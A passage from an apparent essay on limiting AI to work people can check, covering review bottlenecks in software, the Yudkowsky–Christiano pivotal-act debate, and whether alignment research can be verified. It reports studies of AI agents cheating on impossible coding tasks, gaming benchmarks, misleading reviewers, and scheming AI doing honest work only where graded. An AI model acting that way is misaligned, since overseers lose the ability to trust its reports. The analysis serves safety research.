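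The two rules can also give different results for trivial work. Suppose nobody checks AI-written product descriptions, one in ten is bad, and a bad one costs 100 in lost sales. Each description then costs 5 to produce, nothing to check and an average of 10 in lost sales, for a total of 15, compared with 50 for a copywriter. AI could do this work under the economic rule but not under the checkable-work rule, unless the standard for such work is very loose.

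The more serious disagreement is about who bears the loss. The company in the first example counted only its own loss of 10,000. If a faulty function leaked customers' data and the total damage was 1,000,000, the expected loss would be 1,000 and delegation would cost 1,045, far more than the programmer. The company would still delegate, because its own expected cost would be only 55. How much a firm or country gives up by refusing to delegate in such cases is a separate question.

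The estimate of *p* is also the easiest to get wrong, because it is usually based on ordinary mistakes and could be far too low for a generator that is trying to get bad work accepted.

### What has happened in software

Software should be among the easiest work to check, since a computer can run tests in seconds. It is also the kind of work researchers have the most evidence about.

Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* reports that Catalini and colleagues cite the rise in AI accuracy on the SWE-bench test, from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year, as a sign that AI output is growing faster than people's ability to verify it. SWE-bench gives an AI real bugs from open-source projects and accepts a repair if it passes a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a version with 500 problems screened by people. The audit examined 138 problems that AI models often failed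 and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct repairs. It also found that leading models had already seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

The faulty tests affected at least 82 problems, about a sixth of the set. Errors of this kind would make the checkable-work rule less efficient but not less safe, and the audit figure doesn't measure how often the tests accept a bad repair. But it shows that even tests people have already screened can be wrong quite often.

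*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a software company's records to examine what happens when output grows faster than checking. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

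The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from about 21 pull requests a month to 44. AI caused only part of that increase, and the researchers' main estimate is that it raised a developer's output by about 50%. The company's total pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check.

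Much of the checking passed to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

The share of changes that the company later undid stayed about the same. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but don't rule out other harm to quality, because the measure misses hidden defects, system failures and code that is hard to maintain. Human reviews may rarely have caught anything important, or the problems that the missing reviews would have caught may not have surfaced yet. Under a strict checkable-work rule, the one-third of changes that no person reviewed could go ahead only if the tests and AI reviewers met the standard,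 and the study didn't measure how reliable those reviewers were.

The study supplies one real cost figure for the decision rule. By April 2026 the company was spending about $856 a month per developer on its main AI coding tool, or roughly $19 per pull request. The company is unusual in having unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so others may see smaller gains and different costs.

The gains also shrink between writing code and releasing software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The increase reached 140% when interactive coding agents were added, and 180% when agents that work by themselves were added too. But according to MIT Sloan, the developers started only 50%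 more projects and published only 30% more releases. App stores gained new apps, but total usage didn't rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. If AI effort became half as expensive relative to human effort, producers would use only about 19% more of it for each unit of human effort. The two are poor substitutes, so human effort still limits output even when code is cheap.

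Checking is only one of the limits on how much useful software AI produces. Somebody also has to decide what is worth building, and people have limited time to try new apps, even good ones. Quartz (2026) notes that the study measures quality by app-store ratings and downloads and leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and that some of the extra code may not have been released yet. Quartz also cites a trial by the research organisation METR in which developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR used early-2025 tools and has since found some signs of a speed-up, but the trial suggests that users' impressions are not a reliable substitute for checking.

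If people remain the bottleneck, cheaper AI will do little to expand the work worth handing to AI. In the invented example of the tested function, making the AI free would cut the total cost from 55 to 50, while halving the cost of checking would cut it to 35.

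## Is checkable work enough to protect the world from more dangerous AI?

Suppose the leading AI developer restricts its AI to checkable work, and nothing the AI produces does any harm. A year later, another developer builds an unrestricted system and loses control of it. The first developer's caution delayed the danger by a year, which helps only if people used that year to prepare. The case for the restriction therefore depends partly on whether checkable work can protect people from unrestricted systems in time.

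Yudkowsky thinks it isn't. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he responds to people who ask why nobody uses AI only for some safe task. He argues that either the task needs an AI too powerful to be safe, or doing it won't stop someone else from destroying the world six months later.

### Yudkowsky's argument, step by step

Yudkowsky thinks that the first people to have AGI must use it for a "pivotal" act, one large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual illustration is burning all the world's GPUs, or graphics chips. He doesn't recommend this, but he thinks it only mildly overstates how powerful the act would have to be. Points 28 to 30 of his list explain why people couldn't check an AI's plan for such an act. With that background, the argument has five premises:

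1. Protecting the world takes a decisive act.
2. People can't perform that act today, or they wouldn't need AI for it.
3. An AI that can perform it must know things about the world that people don't.
4. To check the AI's plan, people would have to work out everything the plan will cause.
5. They can't do this if the plan depends on things they don't know.

It follows that people can't check any AI output that would protect the world. The second premise is true almost by definition, and the fifth is hard to dispute. The first, third and fourth are the most open to challenge.

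### Does the AI have to know something people don't?

People may know how to do a task but lack the time. Suppose a country's power grid runs on 10 million lines of old code, and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour. Reading all of it would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one person working full time. An AI that read it all in a week would not need any knowledge that human reviewers lack.

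*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a reappraisal of the list by a LessWrong writer who is not an alignment researcher, gives computer security as a counterexample to point 30. The writer says that AI models are much better than the writer at security research, but that as of April 2026 they do basically nothing the writer couldn't follow if the models explained it. The models do better because they work faster, never get tired and test dozens of cases that a person wouldn't bother with.

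An AI can also discover something new that is easy to confirm afterwards, such as the combination of a safe.

These examples concern present AI and ordinary problems, whereas Yudkowsky is writing about systems far more capable than people. One commenter on the reappraisal defends him with the example of tiny machines designed to destroy GPUs. People might eventually understand the design, but they could need months or years to be sure that the machines would attack only GPUs and not people or the AI's off switch. So the third premise is wrong about protective work that is merely laborious, but much more plausible for technology unlike anything that exists. The restriction is meant for the early years of transformative AI, when more of the useful work is likely to be laborious.

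### Does a check have to foresee every consequence?

Yudkowsky's example of an incomprehensible invention is an air conditioner shown to people in the thirteenth century. Even with the full design, they wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because they don't know the physics. But they could still check that it cools a room by switching it on and feeling the air.

People checking an AI's work could still miss something important. In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley showed that a new refrigerant gas was neither poisonous nor flammable by breathing it in and blowing out a candle with it. In 1974 other chemists warned that gases of this kind could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Midgley wasn't trying to deceive anyone, and he was right about the two dangers he tested for. A hostile AI could deliberately choose a product whose harm would take decades to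 notice.

Yudkowsky is right that people can't foresee everything a new product will do. The same is true of ordinary products, though, and a safety check needs only to show that the harm stays within some limit. The water tank checker, for example, showed only that the level couldn't leave the permitted band.

How easy it is to limit the harm depends on the output. Carlsmith notes that even an extremely intelligent AI couldn't fool you about the prime factors of a reasonably sized number, but he is less confident about a solar cell. An arbitrarily powerful AI might build one that passes all your tests and still doesn't work as intended. We trust such tests partly because ordinary companies make the cells we use them on.

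People can also limit the harm by using a product in stages. A vaccine that can't spread from person to person can hurt only those who receive it, so doctors can give it to 30 volunteers before 30,000. A machine that copies itself can't be tested this way if the first copy might escape. The fourth premise is wrong about the vaccine but nearly true of the machine, and Yudkowsky thinks only something about as powerful as the machine would be enough to protect the world.

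### Does one act have to do the job?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano rejects the idea of a pivotal act. He thinks aligned AI could shorten the dangerous period in several ways, none of which has to be decisive by itself. It could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the "free energy" (unused opportunities) that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, a hostile AI can't take over a million badly protected computers if someone has already secured them.

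Modest contributions could add up, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose unrestricted AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in each of the next five years. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Now suppose ten checked projects each reduce the remaining yearly chance by 15%. Together they cut it to 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, of its original level. The yearly chance falls to about 4%, and the five-year chance to about 18%.

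Checkable work can protect the world only if each project reduces the overall danger. If there are eleven ways to attack and ten projects each block one, a capable attacker will use the eleventh, and the projects may achieve almost nothing. Modest defences are therefore more useful against a careless or limited AI than against one that can search for the gap. Christiano agrees that people would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were already running, but he hopes that less powerful systems will have done a lot of useful work by then.

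Christiano also expects early transformative AI to learn from small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, at first with many people involved. The 2026 reappraisal credits him with predicting how companies now train AI. This is a good sign for the restriction, because people can check small tasks as they go. But they also have to check that the pieces work together, because a project can fail even when each piece is sound.

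The same method speeds up dangerous work. Another commenter on the reappraisal argues that AI could probably learn to improve itself using tasks that are fairly easy to verify, while the most important alignment work is hard to verify. If so, a developer could obey the checkable-work rule and still bring the dangerous system closer, because the rule limits which AI work people accept but doesn't require them to use AI for defence.

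A contributor to *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* prefers the term "AI defense system" because nobody yet knows what form the protection would take, and adds that the AI in such a system must be both aligned and capable enough. A system that must respond to attacks as they happen would be a problem for the restriction, because people could check its design in advance but couldn't review each response.

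In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith argues that the goal should be to make civilisation more competent at the margin, because trying to guarantee safety no matter how hard the problem is may not be the best use of resources. By that standard, a project that lowers the risk from 20% to 18% is worth doing, even though it protects nobody in the worst case. He also warns that too much attention to provable safety could draw effort away from less rigorous measures that work. A very strict version of the checkable-work rule might do the same.

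Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the problem in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers must be smart enough to be dangerous, and that people have no way to check whether its alignment proposal is safe or effective. This claim is narrower than point 30 because it covers only alignment proposals, not every decisive output. Their critic in Lawfare objects that the book doesn't settle what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Checkable work would have to help during that period.

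MIRI now also campaigns for an international agreement to stop building such systems. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that the main developers could only delay the danger by holding back, because five other groups would be able to build a dangerous system within two years of the first one. The 2026 reappraisal argues that governments could hold everyone back for longer than two years if they were serious, because training the most advanced AI takes more and more hardware. If a treaty is possible, people could perform the decisive act themselves, and AI would only need to help with tasks like monitoring. Modest projects that people can check would then be much more valuable than in Yudkowsky's original argument.

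### Which projects could people check?

The table compares seven protective projects with four kinds of work that resist checking. The times are rough judgements.

| Work | What people check | Who checks | How long it takes | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening critical software | The old attack fails and the program still works | Maintainers, using tests or proofs | Minutes to days for each repair | Holes nobody has found, and whether owners install the repair |
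| Tamper-evident monitoring hardware | Attackers can't open a device without leaving a trace | Engineers from rival countries | Months to years | Attacks nobody tried, and chips outside the agreement |
| Diagnostics | Results match samples of known status | Laboratories | Days to weeks | Accuracy on new strains |
| Vaccines | Fewer vaccinated people fall ill | Trial doctors and regulators | Months to years | Rare or late side effects |
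| Brain emulation | Traced cells match expert tracings, and simulated activity matches recordings | Neuroscientists | Hours for one tracing, years for a brain | Whether the emulation keeps the person's judgement and values |
| Other enhancement of researchers | Treated people stay healthy and reason better | Doctors and psychologists | Years to decades | Effects on character |
| Evidence of danger | Another team gets the same behaviour from the same model | Government institutes and rival companies | Days to weeks | Whether later models behave the same way, and whether governments act |
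| Strategy | Figures and sources are right | Analysts | Hours for the facts, years for the outcome | Whether the plan is wise |
| Diplomacy | A treaty's clauses are consistent | Lawyers | Days for the text, years for the outcome | Whether the other side will keep its word |
| Military command | An order is lawful and possible | Officers | Often minutes or less | How the enemy will respond |
| Persuasion | People changed their minds | Pollsters | Days | Whether their new beliefs are true |

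Hardening software is the best candidate for protective work that can be checked. Checks are quick, and proofs already cover some important code. Getting people to install the fixes is the slow part. Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that hadn't installed the fix. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, warn that cost and a lack of organisational capacity can delay or prevent adoption even where a fix exists.

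A treaty limiting AI training would need hardware that records what chips have been doing and shows whether anyone has opened it. Each country could examine a random sample of devices. If a cheat had altered 1% of a large number of devices, and an examination always revealed the alteration, a sample of 300 would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing every altered device. The difficult part is making sure that the examination reveals the alteration. An AI that designed the device might leave a weakness that only it knew about, so each country should have its own engineers, and its own AI, try to break the device.

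Vaccines would protect people if someone used AI to design a disease, but checking that they work would take up most of the development time. After Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. The first results from large trials came in November. In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial, 8 vaccinated people fell ill with Covid, compared with 162 in a placebo group of almost equal size, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. An AI that designed a vaccine in an hour would have saved only a few days.

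The trial also couldn't rule out rare side effects, a limit that better design can't remove. About 21,700 people received the vaccine. If a side effect doesn't appear in *n* people, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, which here is roughly 1 in 7,000. A vaccine against a disease that nobody has released yet is even harder to check, because nobody in the trial would catch the disease. Researchers would have to rely on animal tests and on antibodies in volunteers' blood. Diagnostics are easier to check because a laboratory can test them on stored samples without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

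Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancing human researchers. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they say that enhanced people could never match a superintelligence but might help humanity find a way out. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* adds that faster human science would weaken the case for rushing to build superhuman AI. Carlsmith sees a further advantage in that enhanced people might have human-like values by default, whereas developers would have to work out how to give an AI such values.

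The obstacle is time, because changing the genes of embryos would produce adult researchers only after a couple of decades. A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* who spent several years studying this approach doubts that there is time for even one generation. Brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a person's brain, would be faster once it worked, because people could copy the emulation and speed it up. AI is well suited to some of the steps, such as tracing cells in brain images and correcting the tracings, which a commenter on the 2026 reappraisal suggests automating. Experts can check samples of both. But checking the tracings would not stop AI researchers from using half-understood findings about the brain before the biologists had finished, a risk that Yudkowsky and Soares note.

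Gathering evidence of danger may be the quickest project. If an AI finds a test in which a leading model lies to its operators, a government institute can run the same test to confirm the result. Carlsmith thinks automated research would be useful for this even if it couldn't solve alignment, because the evidence could persuade people to hold back. But Christiano thinks there is a good chance the world would react in a totally unproductive way even if everyone agreed about the risk, and says Covid further lowered his confidence in its response.

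### Work that people would have to keep for themselves

Evidence and persuasion can be hard to tell apart, because an AI could use either to convince governments that more advanced AI is dangerous. If it wrote speeches, a poll could measure precisely how well they persuaded people, but not whether they were true. A test that others can repeat helps people find out whether the danger is real. A rule that limits AI to checkable work can therefore allow it to design the test while people present the findings.

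Strategy and diplomacy have no measure of quality, not even a misleading one. Carlsmith says that in fields such as futurism and some kinds of political debate, people have mostly had to rely on thinking, and their record of reaching agreement is much weaker than in science. Some of the most important tasks for protecting the world are of this kind. Gekker and colleagues ranked priorities for AI security, drawing on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts. A national strategy for deterring other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI came first in importance. Research on generating secure code came fifth, a tamper-proof module to guard AI models against theft came eighth, and formal verification of security properties came ninth. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, but this doesn't obviously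 give them a reason to rank deterrence first.

In October 1962, American military chiefs advised President Kennedy to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, but he chose a naval blockade. Soviet forces already had short-range nuclear weapons on the island, which American officials learned only decades later. Kennedy had no way to check that week which option was safer. Under the checkable-work rule, an AI could have counted the missile launchers in aerial photographs, because an analyst could recount them, but it could not have advised him whether to bomb the sites.

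## Can research on aligning AI be checked?

Very capable AI would be limited to checkable work because researchers don't yet know how to make it reliably do what people intend. The restriction could give them time to find out, and that time would be far more useful if AI could do some of the research. Under the rule, AI may do this research only where people can check the results. Carlsmith thinks people can check a large part of alignment research and use that part to make the rest safe to automate. Bowkis and colleagues think people can't reliably check the final judgement of whether an AI is safe, and that a great deal of good research could still lead to the wrong answer.

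### Numbers, experiments and arguments

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it.

"Number-go-up" work, which tries to improve a measurement, is the easiest alignment research to judge. If a researcher claims to have cut the rate at which a model cheats on coding tests from 20% to 5%, anyone with the model and the tests can measure the rate again.

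Normal science, such as biology or physics, takes more judgement, because researchers must decide whether an experiment was a good one and what its results mean. Carlsmith thinks scientists have done this fairly well because they can keep testing their ideas against new data and can check mathematics reliably. He counts much alignment research as normal science. One of his examples is a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. Someone who doubts their explanation can test it by training another model on different data. Such experiments run at the speed of computers and often need less computing power than capabilities research.

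Carlsmith calls research conceptual when people can judge the result only by thinking and arguing about it. He doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity, though it was a huge conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions. His examples from alignment include describing ways that future AI might go wrong and writing a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Alignment researchers disagree about which existing work in their field is good, so it isn't clear whose judgement an AI's work would have to satisfy.

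Carlsmith's plan relies on automating the experimental work first. The goal is an AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, which he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). Building one should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, so people who could do the latter unaided could also build an alignment MVP and then use its help. He is cautiously optimistic that building one mostly takes many more experiments of the kind researchers already run.

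Automated researchers could then run experiments on how to judge conceptual work. For example, they could plant a subtle mistake in a philosophical argument and test whether people who missed it can find it with AI help. They could train an AI only on text written before a certain date and compare its forecasts with what happened afterwards. Or they could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities can use the AI to reproduce them.

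The checkable-work rule would allow all of these experiments, because each has a known right answer. If they showed that a method of judging arguments was reliable, people could permit more kinds of work. But a method that finds planted mistakes may miss ones that arise naturally, particularly those nobody yet recognises as mistakes. Carlsmith also accepts that a safety case for the alignment MVP would be partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. People would have to make that judgement before they had the AI meant to help with it.

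### Inferring safety from indirect evidence

Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on that judgement. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people produce an "overall safety assessment" of the next one, which estimates the probability that it isn't scheming. People deploy the new AI if that probability is high enough. Bowkis and colleagues set aside the danger that the AI systems doing the research might sabotage it, and argue that the plan could fail even if none of those systems is scheming.

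Researchers can't safely give an AI the chance to seize power and see what it does, so they have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and tools that read a model's internal activity. Suppose a model lies in 1 of 1,000 test conversations. Anyone can check that result by counting the lies again. But predicting whether the model would lie while running a company's computer network, with nobody watching, requires judging how closely the test resembles the real situation, and everyone who makes that judgement could be wrong in the same way.

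Physicists were wrong about the aether for decades before experiments corrected them. In alignment research, the first clear sign of an error could be harm from the AI, because people would already have deployed it based on the mistaken assessment.

### When ten studies agree

Somebody also has to combine the evidence. Suppose ten studies all give reassuring results about an AI, and each had a 10% chance of doing so even if the AI were dangerous. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would give reassuring results about a dangerous AI is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

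Now suppose all ten rely on the assumption that the AI behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and there is a 5% chance that this is false. If it is false, every study misleads, so the chance that all ten mislead is at least 5%. That is 500 million times higher than if their errors were independent. Each study can still have a 10% chance of misleading overall, so examining the studies one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem.

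The difference matters for the decision to deploy. Suppose that people initially put the chance that the AI is dangerous at 20%, and that a safe AI always gets reassuring results. After one reassuring study, the chance of danger is 0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or 2.4%. The other results in the table come from the same formula, with 0.1, the chance that one study misleads, replaced by the chance that all the studies do.

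| Evidence so far | Chance that the AI is dangerous |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One reassuring study | 2.4% |
| Ten reassuring studies with independent errors | 1 in 40 billion |
| Ten reassuring studies that share the assumption | 1.2% |
| The same ten, plus a test that supports the assumption and would expose a false one 80% of the time | 0.25% |

When the studies share an assumption, the last nine only halve the risk, and ninety more would barely reduce it further. Testing the assumption directly reduces the risk more than those nine studies do, but people can run that test only if someone has noticed the assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the "persona selection model", a theory of why AI assistants might behave like humans.

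Comparing studies in pairs can miss such links. For example, if you toss two fair coins and record as a third result whether they match, no single result helps you guess another, but any two determine the third. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed models couldn't do this would fail at the same time.

Asking an AI to pick out a few important studies would leave fewer links to worry about, but people would then be relying on the AI's judgement of what is important. Specialists in safety cases have proposed mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another in networks, which would help with the known assumptions.

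### Why reviewers may miss an AI's mistakes

Human researchers also make errors and share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to spot. The most important is probably that AIs are trained on human approval.

Suppose an AI's first 1,000 papers contain 50 arithmetic errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 errors of interpretation, of which they catch 10%. The reviewers find 50 errors and miss 50. Training then reduces each kind of error in proportion to how often the reviewers catch it, so the next 1,000 papers contain 5 arithmetic errors and 45 errors of interpretation. This time the reviewers find 9 errors, 82% fewer than before, but miss 41, only 18% fewer. The research has improved, but by much less than the reviewers would think.

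An AI may also make mistakes that no person would make. It might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name the model being tested can see. A reviewer may not look for a mistake this odd, even though it is easy to fix.

Reviewers will also have more to read, because AI can produce far more research than people can, and hurried reviewers catch fewer mistakes. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human reviewers commented on a smaller share of proposed changes as output grew. In alignment research, a larger body of evidence also has more hidden links between studies. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may share blind spots, whereas human researchers differ more from one another.

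Finally, a method for aligning superhuman AI may depend on ideas that people can't follow at all. This matters less in the early years, when the goal is research at the level of the best human experts.

These are arguments, not measurements. The measurements that Bowkis and colleagues cite, such as the 45% rate at which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat, come from impossible coding tasks. In Anthropic's tests, telling the model not to cheat cut that rate to 12.5%. But researchers could count the cheating only because they knew the tasks had no honest solution. The figures don't show how often an AI misleads people on a question whose answer nobody knows.

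### What automated researchers have managed

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 a research problem on which progress could be measured with a single number. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, some of which are wrong. This stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% when trained on correct answers, a score of 0.23 means the strong model reaches about 65%, and 0.97 means about 79%.

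Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents also found shortcuts. On a set of mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they could score well without addressing the research problem. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect they set the method up badly.

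Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find ways of training a small model to misbehave less. Each method was limited to about half an hour of training on one chip.

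The agents tried to raise a score that combined three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result a method had closed:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap. The researchers took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which lowers the score when results are uneven. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability, barred the agents from training on benchmark data, and kept one benchmark hidden to see whether the gains carried over to it.

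The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it scored, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. The best of many attempts also tends to look better than it is, because luck helps determine which one scores highest. For deception, Anthropic reports that the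 agents closed 85% of the gap and people 20%, but the human figure is the average of six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is promising for the plan of using each AI to align the next. But the audit covered only those ten problems, and Sonnet 5 had been working to improve that score.

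Another AI, also Opus 4.8, looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the 39 involved rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Eight involved trying to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan, and none of those reached the top three. The true rate could be higher, because one copy of a model may overlook what another copy does.

People had already done much of the difficult work by choosing the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a new or rare kind of misbehaviour may have no benchmark, leaving agents with nothing to optimise. Their title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, does not. Under the checkable-work rule, a developer could accept the finding that a method reduces deception on certain tests, but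 people would still have to judge whether the model is now honest.

AI has done much worse at research that can't be scored with a number. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model's input differs from its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and more money for experiments. One of the original paper's authors graded the result.

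The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents started with sensible ideas but dropped them after small tests, and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. In the second project, the agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called this "a huge leap". Declaring an AI safe because several tests had found nothing wrong would be a similar leap.

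The agents weren't dishonest. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped exciting claims when the evidence contradicted them. AI reviewers caught many of the faults that human experts later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether these reviewers would recognise a good one.

The tests covered only two projects, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers also say that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, although that agent found better data. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models, including Opus 5.

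### Why capabilities research may gain more

Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want directly. They train a model, test it on a benchmark, change the training and test again. If the change was a mistake, they lose some time and computing power. Alignment researchers have to work with proxies, and a mistake in the final assessment could be catastrophic.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the checkable-work rule lets AI do 80% of capabilities research but only 40% of alignment research, and that AI does its share ten times as fast as people. A capabilities project that used to take 100 days now takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, while an alignment project of the same length takes 60 + 4 = 64. Capabilities research becomes 3.6 times as fast, and alignment research only 1.6 times. To close the gap, the developer would have to hire more alignment researchers or hold back capabilities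 research. Giving alignment more AI time wouldn't be enough, because 60 of the 64 days are human work.

Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that companies also need to judge difficult work. An AI that flatters its users can mislead a company about the company's own business plan, and an AI that cheats on tests spoils capabilities research too. Developers therefore have strong commercial reasons to find better ways of checking, which alignment researchers could also use. But he warns that these methods may arrive too late. Developers might concentrate on capabilities research and turn to biology and other sciences only once they had much more powerful AI, which could be more likely to scheme. Chen and colleagues have a related worry. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each test took half an hour, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only when an AI works for days.

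Dropping the restriction would not solve the problem. AI could then also do the remaining 60 days of alignment work quickly, but people wouldn't know whether to believe the results.

### Learning from easier tasks

One way past the limit is to train an AI on tasks that people can check and hope it does equally well on tasks they can't. Carlsmith illustrates this with physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can check answers only at the first two. They could train the AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well there, they have some reason to trust its answers at level 3.

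This works only if the AI tries equally hard at every level. A scheming AI could do honest work on the levels that people can mark and mislead them on the third. Bowkis and colleagues describe a problem that could arise even without scheming. Suppose people train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. If those tests don't measure honesty, the AI could become excellent at predicting their results and still design experiments with the same fault.

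Some developers hope that practising an ever wider range of checkable tasks will also make AI better at tasks that can't be checked. AI already writes well, for example, although nobody can define good writing exactly. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so developers can train for it directly. AI's success at writing is therefore little evidence that it will do well at tasks where people's judgement is unreliable.

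### Helping people to check

The other way is to use AI to improve the checking, which researchers call scalable oversight. In one method, debate, one AI argues that a piece of research is sound and another tries to find flaws. A person then has to judge only the point the AIs disagree about. Another method breaks a large question into smaller ones that people can answer.

Carlsmith doubts that these methods can make up for a large difference in knowledge. He thinks a big team of untrained online workers would struggle to judge new string theory research, even with AI systems debating it for them. But judging work at the level of the best human experts, which is all the alignment MVP requires, should be much easier than judging superhuman work.

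Bowkis and colleagues raise a problem that remains even if each small question is easier. Debate suits an argument in which every step is necessary, because one false step defeats it. A safety assessment based on ten overlapping studies has no single decisive step. People would have to judge how strong each study is and combine those judgments, allowing for what the studies have in common, and there is no good existing method for doing that. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing new methods on questions that experts can answer but other people can't, so that the experts can tell whether a method worked. They also suggest asking an AI to replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. A separate AI would try to predict the original findings from the new studies, which would be scored on how accurate those predictions were.

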